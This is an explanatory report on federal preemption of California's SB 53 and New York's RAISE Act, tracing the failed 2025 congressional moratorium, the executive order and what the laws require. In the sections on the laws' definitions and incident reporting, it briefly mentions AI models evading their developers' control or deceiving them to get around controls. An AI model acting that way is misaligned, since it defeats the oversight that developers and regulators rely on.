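# Federal preemption and the durability of US state frontier AI safety laws

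## How federal law can override a state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the first two state laws to place safety duties on companies building the most capable AI models. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more computation than a threshold set in the law, usually 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Since May 2025, members of Congress, the White House, federal agencies and some companies have tried to block, displace or strike down state AI laws. Two attempts in Congress failed in 2025, one by a Senate vote of 99 to 1, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge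 and discourage such laws. A year later, the campaign had still not produced a federal statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Protections against catastrophic misuse of a model can take years to build and longer to show benefits, so a company that expects the legal duty to end may see less reason to start. Judging how likely the two laws are to survive, and whether doubt about their survival already weakens them, requires some background in constitutional law.

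### The kinds of preemption

Preemption occurs when a valid federal law displaces a state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides the Supreme Court's cases into those where Congress expressly displaced state law and those where judges infer preemption from the structure and purpose of a federal scheme.

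Express preemption requires a clause in the federal statute that bars state law. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, so the Supreme Court ruled against California's extra rules for slaughterhouses, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both sets. The federal railroad safety statute displaces state rules only where a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, and the Court read that word narrowly. Federal speed limits barred state-law claims about a train's speed, but federal rules on grade crossings did not bar a claim about inadequate warning devices. Even wording like the meat-inspection clause can allow a state duty that matches the federal one, as the Court held in cases on pesticide labels and medical devices. So if Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, a few words in one clause would determine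 whether California could keep enforcing its own version.

Courts can infer field preemption without such a clause, where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Pennsylvania, for example, could not run its own registration scheme for foreigners once Congress had enacted a complete one. Field preemption displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones, and the Court has warned against inferring it too quickly just because a federal scheme is detailed. A national security argument against state AI laws looks weak for now, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. Opponents might argue that catastrophic AI risk is a national security matter and so belongs to the federal government alone, but in the registration case, and in a later one about Massachusetts's penalties on companies doing business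 with Burma, the Court judged the state law against a federal statute that already dealt with the subject.

Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, nobody can obey both laws at once. For example, federal law required makers of generic drugs to keep the brand-name drug's label, so they could not add the warning that state injury law required. In the second, compliance with both laws is possible, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. This second type, obstacle preemption, has been losing support. Justice Thomas rejects it because it lets judges strike down state laws for clashing with purposes that appear nowhere in a statute's text, and Justice Gorsuch has joined his call to abandon it, though Adkins and colleagues described their position as a minority view in 2023. The Court also sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to override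 the states' ordinary powers over health and safety, but it has applied that presumption inconsistently, and several federal appeals courts no longer apply it to express preemption clauses. On balance, a general federal policy in favour of AI innovation would be unlikely to override SB 53, but a clearly worded preemption clause very likely would.

### Floors, ceilings, moratoria and savings clauses

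Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state rules but leaves more protective ones in force. Under the federal law on electronic fund transfers, for example, a state law does not count as inconsistent if it gives consumers greater protection. Ceiling preemption sets a federal maximum that states may not exceed.

Congress sometimes writes a ceiling into a statute, as it did for meat inspection, and courts sometimes infer one that the statute doesn't state. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court concluded that federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, so a plaintiff could not use state law to argue that a car should have had a driver's airbag. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule also gave carmakers a choice, but the Court allowed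 a state claim about a rear seatbelt because it thought the choice was not a significant aim of the rule. If a federal AI standard is meant to be a floor, saying so in the text would reduce the risk that a court treats it as a ceiling.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would both survive a federal floor wherever they are the stricter law. A federal ceiling on the same subjects would remove their additional duties, and developers would owe only what Congress had enacted, which might be very little. A floor can be difficult to apply, though, because somebody has to decide which of two laws protects more. That is much harder for disclosure rules, where one law might require faster incident reports and the other more detailed ones, than for a speed limit. The federal statute on real-estate settlements gives the decision to a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If an AI statute did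 the same, whether stricter state laws survived would depend partly on who ran the agency. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading House bill, called for floor preemption.

A moratorium is a ban on passing or enforcing state laws for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. If Congress imposes one directly, it is in effect express preemption with an end date. A moratorium with no federal rule produces removal without replacement, meaning that a state duty ends and no comparable federal duty takes its place. For a developer weighing a long-term investment, this differs from a federal takeover, which might keep most of the duty in federal law.

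A savings clause is a provision of a federal law that lists the state laws it leaves in force. The House bill that Trahan sponsors has several, which would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules, among other things. Such clauses protect less than they seem to. The statute in *Geier* had a savings clause for common-law liability, and the Court relied on that clause in holding that the statute did not expressly preempt the lawsuit against the carmaker. But it held that the lawsuit was still preempted because it conflicted with the regulators' purpose. Adkins and colleagues conclude that courts use savings clauses of this sort to interpret a preemption clause but do not treat them as automatic protection for state law.

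### Three routes by which a state law can fail

News reports often conflate three different events. A federal statute can displace a state law, a court can invalidate it under the Constitution, or the state can give it up because of threats to its funding or threats of a lawsuit. When Trump signed Executive Order 14365, headlines at several large news organisations announced that he had blocked state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) collected these headlines and called them an elementary mistake, and it was right about the law.

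Congress can override state law, and a federal agency can do so only with authority that Congress has given it. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Supremacy Clause's phrase "Laws of the United States" to include regulations that an agency properly adopts under a statute. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court had ruled against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because an agency may not preempt state law merely because it thinks that doing so would best serve federal policy. This limit on agency power is a serious problem for any attempt to displace state AI laws by regulation. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Vermont legislators, noted that Congress has given the FCC no clear authority over AI development.

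A court can strike down a state law under the Constitution without any action by Congress. The court decides whether the law violates the Constitution's own limits, such as the Commerce Clause's limits on state burdens on interstate trade or the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech (speech that the government requires of a person or company). Only a court can do this, and only after someone with standing sues, whether a developer or the Justice Department. Congress may authorise state regulation that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, but it cannot authorise a First Amendment violation. A federal statute with the same disclosure duty would face the same First Amendment objection, so a compelled-speech ruling against a state law could also rule out a federal replacement.

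The executive branch can threaten to sue a state or withhold a grant unless it drops an AI law, but the law stays in force until the state's legislature repeals or amends it. Such threats can work even when they are unlawful. When the Department of Transportation made its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement, states sued, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island found the conditions unlawful, partly because they exceeded what Congress had authorised. Bullock (2025) discusses that case in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, but still thinks the order's funding threat has more potential to affect state AI legislation than anything else in it. A state that would eventually win in court may not want to wait years for its money. He expects politicians in strongly Democratic states to fight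 even at the cost of some federal funds, which makes the funding threat less dangerous to the California and New York laws than to bills in poorer or Republican-led states.

An executive order is an instruction from the President to officials who answer to him, so by itself it can only work through pressure or by directing agencies and government lawyers to pursue the other two routes. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an International Court of Justice judgment about foreign prisoners, but the Texas courts refused because of the state's limits on repeat petitions. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas and held that the memorandum was not federal law capable of preempting those limits. It wrote that a President's authority must "stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution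 itself". Executive Order 14365 seems to reflect this limit, since it states that the administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a national standard. *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, Bissett's commentary for insurance agents, says that a statutory moratorium would have opened the way to preemption, while the order left state laws no more exposed to legal challenge than before.

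### Misuse safeguards and the case for a legal duty

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting help with catastrophic harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), limits on who may use the riskiest capabilities, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. They also include security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the other protections.

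Customers have little reason to pay for these safeguards. A firm that buys access to a model for writing software gets no better software from a filter that blocks a stranger's question about pathogens. It may get slightly worse service, because filters can slow answers down and sometimes refuse innocent requests. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the sale who would otherwise have been victims. The benefit is also hard to see, because it is the absence of a disaster, perhaps years after the company spent the money. Developers do have some incentives to invest in safeguards. A developer whose model helped to cause a mass killing could face ruinous lawsuits, and some corporate and government buyers care a good deal about security. Still, a company that spends heavily on safeguards is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not, and a duty on all of them removes part of that disadvantage.

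How much the two state laws add is debatable. Bullock describes SB 53 as a light-touch law requiring the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If he is right, the law mainly makes it hard for developers to abandon the practice once it becomes expensive, and a developer that expected the law to be overridden would feel less bound by it.

California had first tried a stronger measure, SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have exposed developers to liability to keep large models from contributing to "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck (2024) explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed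 by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and so might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved as dangerous. He thought California acting alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as the rules were based on evidence. Wiener's office responded that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions, only unenforceable voluntary commitments. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

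## Congress tries to freeze state AI laws, May to December 2025

A few months before Newsom signed SB 53, House Republicans tried to make laws like it unenforceable through that year's main tax and spending bill, which Trump called the Big Beautiful Bill. In mid-May 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into his committee's part of the bill, and the committee approved it on party lines, as The Markup (2025) reported. Shortly before the full House voted, the drafters limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

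### What the House text would have done

The ban shared a section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* with an ordinary spending item, $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. Under the ban, no state or locality could enforce, for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still pass such laws, as Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in Cantwell (2025), *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but she doubted that they would bother if they could not enforce them. The section put no federal duties on AI developers, so it would have removed any state duty it reached without replacing it.

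The ban would probably have covered a state law requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The bill defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational or machine-learning techniques "to produce outputs from a defined set of inputs", which plainly covers a frontier model. The bill's reference to interstate commerce would not have helped the state, since developers sell access to their models across the country. The state's best argument might have been that its law regulated companies' disclosures and not their models, but this looks weak because the bill's exceptions list "documentation" among the requirements a state might impose on a model. Cantwell's summary also names two California disclosure laws that the ban would catch, one on training data and one on labelling AI-generated content.

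The first of the bill's two exceptions covered only laws that met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its adoption. It could impose no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed the same requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. A safety law for frontier developers fails the first two conditions. According to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the second condition left general consumer protection law in force against AI companies. That may have been the intention, but read literally, the exception required a law to meet all three conditions, and no consumer protection statute has the primary purpose of speeding up AI adoption. A state would have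 had a stronger argument that a general statute does not regulate AI at all.

The second exception protected any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". A state could have used this exception by making it a crime to withhold a safety framework. A law backed only by civil fines would have become unenforceable, so states would have had an incentive to write harsher laws. The Senate's first version dropped the exception.

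### Why the Senate turned the ban into a spending condition

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a tax and spending bill pass by simple majority, but the Byrd rule, part of the Congressional Budget Act, bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose effect on it is merely incidental to a policy aim. Any senator can object to a provision. According to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), the presiding officer then rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Because forbidding California to enforce a law neither raises nor spends federal money, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought a freestanding ban unlikely to survive a Byrd rule objection.

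Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision so that the main penalty for violating it was financial. His text of 5 June, reproduced in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the House's operative sentence almost word for word. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service, and allowed states to spend it on AI infrastructure as well. The Commerce Department could not commit program money to a state that enforced its AI laws, and could take back money it had already committed.

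The two parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the condition as first written applied to any money in the program. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2025) release, Cantwell accused Cruz of holding $42 billion "hostage". The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, first ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, which Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, called "a surprise move". She then reopened her review, and on 27 June Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the provision only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

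Cruz's committee had by then revised the text and renamed the ban a "temporary pause". Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* quotes the committee's assurance that only states voluntarily taking the new money would have to comply. LawAI's commentary on the revised wording, *The AI moratorium*, agreed that a state could now opt out by refusing its share. But a state that accepted any of the new $500 million and later enforced an AI law could lose all of its broadband funding, including its part of the original $42.45 billion.

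That was a bad deal for a state that already regulated AI. Utah, which had its own AI disclosure law, had been allocated $317 million from the original fund, according to an analysis by Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee. If the department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have gained less than $4 million and put the $317 million at risk. A state with no AI laws and no plans for any could take the money and give up little at first, but it would then have a strong reason not to regulate if new dangers appeared.

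Under the Senate version, California and New York could have turned down the federal money and kept enforcing their AI laws. LawAI named them as examples of wealthy states, keen to regulate AI, that might do so. The House version would have barred enforcement in both states whether or not they agreed. The Senate version stood a better chance under the budget rules only because it gave each state a choice, but the states most likely to enact frontier safety laws were also among those best able to refuse. Letting states choose would also have weakened the supporters' case for uniform rules, because AI law would have differed between states that took the money and states that did not.

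### The five-year compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the ban partly because of her state's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz. It called for a pause of five years instead of ten, with exemptions for state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*.

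The exemptions covered a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis published the same evening, concluded that the new text probably failed to protect the ELVIS Act, since nearly all of that law's burden falls on AI companies. They expected extensive litigation over the phrase, partly because they thought a company facing enforcement could sue to stop it without waiting for the federal government to act. So a state that accepted the money might have had to defend its AI laws in court as well as risk its grant. A frontier safety law was in a worse position than the ELVIS Act because it fit none of the exempted categories and its whole burden fell on AI developers. The compromise would have helped such a law only by ending the freeze sooner.

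Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then offered an amendment, co-sponsored by Cantwell, to remove the provision. Its entire operative text in the U.S. Senate draft was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the provision, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

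### The patchwork argument and its critics

Supporters mainly argued that companies could not cope with different rules in different states. Guthrie gave this as his reason for the ban. In statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork", and the National Retail Federation also endorsed the moratorium. According to CFO Dive, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most because they lack the resources to work through them.

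The number of state AI measures depends on what one counts. NetChoice, a technology trade association, put the number of state AI bills in 2025 at more than 1,000. The Transparency Coalition, which favours state regulation, counted nearly 600 under consideration across 45 states. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted far fewer enacted laws, with 99 in 2024 and 61 in 2025 by the middle of May. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed the ban and estimated that it would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). That figure included rules on self-driving vehicles and other automation.

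The patchwork argument is strongest for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending in twenty states, which have a real compliance problem. It is much weaker for frontier developers. No state had enacted a frontier safety law when the House voted, so these companies faced only the prospect of a patchwork of safety duties. The argument about burdens on small businesses hardly applies to them, because training a model above the computing threshold is enormously expensive. Uniformity still has some value for a rich developer, because two states might set different deadlines for incident reports or define a serious incident differently. But that is an argument for a single federal rule, which the moratorium did not contain.

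Supporters also cited competition with China. NetChoice claimed that the state bills would "kneecap" American companies in competition with foreign rivals, and Chip Pickering, head of the trade association INCOMPAS (2025), called a national AI framework "essential to winning America's AI race with China". This argument counts against a frontier transparency law only if complying with the law would slow a leading developer. A duty to publish safety procedures seems unlikely to do that if Bullock is right that the leading companies already write and publish them.

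The lack of a federal rule was also the opponents' best argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum" across several areas of technology policy. Wiener, who wrote both California safety bills, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that "Congress is incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public." Supporters could reply that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law. But a ten-year pause would have removed much of the pressure to write one, because companies that already had relief from state rules would have had little to gain from a federal bill that imposed new ones.

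### Republican opposition

Many Republicans objected because their own states had AI laws. Besides the ELVIS Act, Cantwell's list of endangered laws included Utah's disclosure law and Montana's law on election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of candidates. Republican senators also worried about the broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). Cruz's rewrite may have added to rural senators' concerns, since it threatened money their constituents were waiting for, as a penalty for laws their own party had passed.

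Others objected on principle. Blackburn, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia saw the ban as federal overreach into state powers, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2025). Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it, which Democrats cited in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, also opposed it, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. The caucus mattered because the amended bill had to go back to the House, which had passed it by a single vote.

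Cantwell also cited the opposition of forty attorneys general, too many for all of them to be Democrats. The National Association of Attorneys General had sent House leaders a letter on 16 May, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) printed in a hearing record. Attorneys general bring many of the cases under state consumer protection and technology laws, so the ban would have limited what their own offices could do. State legislators also wrote to Congress, and the Transparency Coalition counted 260 Republicans and 259 Democrats among the signatories. This suggests that the dispute divided state and federal politicians at least as much as it divided the parties.

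### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

The margin greatly overstates how settled opposition to preemption was. MeriTalk reported that Cruz voted to strike the provision he had championed. Once Blackburn had left the deal and the provision lacked the votes to survive, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it, and the leadership had a much larger bill to pass within days. A vote held around the time of the deal would probably have been far closer.

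Several senators who voted to strike the moratorium also wanted federal law to override state law eventually. Blackburn did not think Congress could block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, welcomed the result as a chance to work on a national framework. The vote is good evidence that a freeze without accompanying federal rules could not pass the Senate in July 2025, but much weaker evidence about a bill that pairs preemption with federal safety duties, because the Senate was not voting on such a bill.

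In July, the Carnegie Endowment thought the collapse of Republican support might discourage another attempt soon. But on 16 September, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill combined a new temporary moratorium with a requirement for a federal plan on AI. Two days later, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on state AI laws, *AI at a Crossroads*, whose full title presented the options as a nationwide strategy or "Californication".

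### The attempt to use the defence bill

By 17 November House Republican leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act for their next attempt at a freeze, according to a Center for American Progress report critical of the effort (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, and members often try to attach unrelated measures to it because few want to vote against it. On 18 November Trump backed the push in a social media post, claiming that state overregulation threatened an investment boom.

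The Byrd rule does not apply to the defence bill, so Congress could have used it to displace state laws directly, instead of relying, as the summer's attempt did, on grants that California or New York might refuse. California had also enacted SB 53 by then, so a frontier safety law already on the books was at risk for the first time. But the defence bill, unlike a reconciliation bill, could be filibustered, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Senate votes from outside their party. In the summer they had failed to unite their own members behind a weaker measure.

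Congress ended 2025 without preempting any state AI law. Trump had turned to Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, which, among other things, revived the idea of using broadband money to pressure the states.

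## California and New York enact SB 53 and the RAISE Act, September 2025 to March 2026

California's Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on the 29th (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the executive order. The two states were in practice setting the safety rules for frontier companies while Congress struggled to settle on federal standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

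Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewrite, which repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who and what the laws cover

The two laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's enacted text, and the New York State Senate website has the amending bill for New York's law. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar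 year.

Most of the duties and all of the main civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue must still publish a basic report at release and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not face those penalties for failing to do so.

A catastrophic risk, in both laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

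- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model does not count.

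This definition clearly covers a terrorist who gets expert advice on a pathogen from a chatbot, but it may not cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid and directs it closely at every step. The cyberattack category requires that no human was meaningfully in charge. A developer can still choose to guard against that kind of attack, but neither state could easily fault a safety framework for leaving it out.

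| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Safety framework | Large developers; yearly review | The same |
| Report at release | All frontier developers; risk assessments from large ones | The same |
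| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
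| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years |
| State agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Main civil penalty, sought by the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
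| Clause on federal preemption | Yes | None |
| Clause displacing local rules | Yes | None |
| Severability clause | Yes | Yes |

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

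New York requires large developers to register, while California does not. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. A developer that fails to file faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The requirement resembles a licence in that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but the section gives the office no power to refuse a company because its safeguards are poor.

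### What developers must disclose and what they must do

The two laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased model weights. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

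Apart from the whistleblower rules, the duty to keep people safe comes almost entirely from the requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow it. Neither law prescribes particular safeguards, such as a classifier, an access limit or a security standard for model weights. Neither prohibits a company from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous, unless the company's own framework rules out the release.

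The laws may imply a minimum, because the framework has to describe how the developer applies mitigations in light of its assessments. A document that identified a bioweapons capability and described no response to it would arguably not comply. New York's wording may be slightly stricter, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's version seems to imply that the developer is doing something about all ten. But neither law contains a test of whether the developer's measures are good enough.

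Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected to this design. The group preferred New York's original bill, which required reasonable safeguards and so gave the public some recourse against companies that failed to provide them. It also complained that SB 53 would be hard to update.

The design is reasonable, though, because a statute that named a particular filter might soon be out of date, and legislators know less than developers about which filters work. Both legislatures also found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. If inconsistent information was the main problem, mandatory disclosure was a sensible response, but it does much less about a company that accurately discloses that its safeguards are weak.

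The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. A company might rationally accept the fine if a safeguard cost more, although bad publicity could cost more than the fine. Neither law explains how to count violations when a breach lasts for months.

### One classifier under the two laws

Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it could give expert-level help with making a pathogen. Its engineers build a classifier to block dangerous biology requests.

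Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to build a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. A developer takes on a legal duty to run one when it commits to doing so in its safety framework, for example by promising to use a classifier on every model above a stated level of biological capability. Switching the classifier off after that is a violation even if nobody is harmed. If a big customer complained about blocked requests and the company quietly exempted it, the attorney general of either state could seek a penalty for breach of the framework. If the company had meanwhile told the public that the classifier covered everyone, that would be a separate violation.

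At release, the company must summarise its assessment of the pathogen risk and the steps it took under the framework, which would normally include the classifier. It may redact details that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets, and it often should, because a full description of a filter helps people get around it. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The company could also lawfully remove the promise from its framework and stop running the classifier. It would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, but neither law requires the justification to be a good one. If the state duty disappeared, the company could make the same change and keep it secret.

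Developers do not have to report misuse as a critical safety incident until harm results, even if a user gets past the classifier and obtains a workable recipe. Theft of the model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt, but that provision covers the model's own behaviour, not what a user does with it.

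A cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep its framework vague, because an attorney general can easily check a promise to run a classifier on every conversation but would struggle to enforce a promise to apply suitable mitigations. So the laws are better at holding a company to specific commitments it has already made than at getting it to make new ones.

### How New York's bill moved towards SB 53

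New York's legislature passed the original version of the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), the bill would have required large developers to implement safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and prohibited them from deploying a model that created such a risk. A company that released a model without safeguards against its bioweapons capability could have broken the law regardless of its published policy.

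The original bill text on the New York State Senate website also required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could misuse a model in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. Reportable safety incidents included events that demonstrably increased that risk, according to the law firm DWT's commentary *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So a serious failure of the classifier might have been reportable before anyone was hurt.

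The bill also used different thresholds. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines started at $10 million and rose to $30 million for later violations.

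The bill did not reach Hochul until December. She proposed replacing its entire text with California's exact wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The agreement kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a new state office to receive them. It cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, though Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

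Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the next session, as New York governors can do. The act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 by a simple count from her signature. The amending bill, which set a later start date, appeared in January, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The original act's tougher duties may therefore technically have been in force for about a week.

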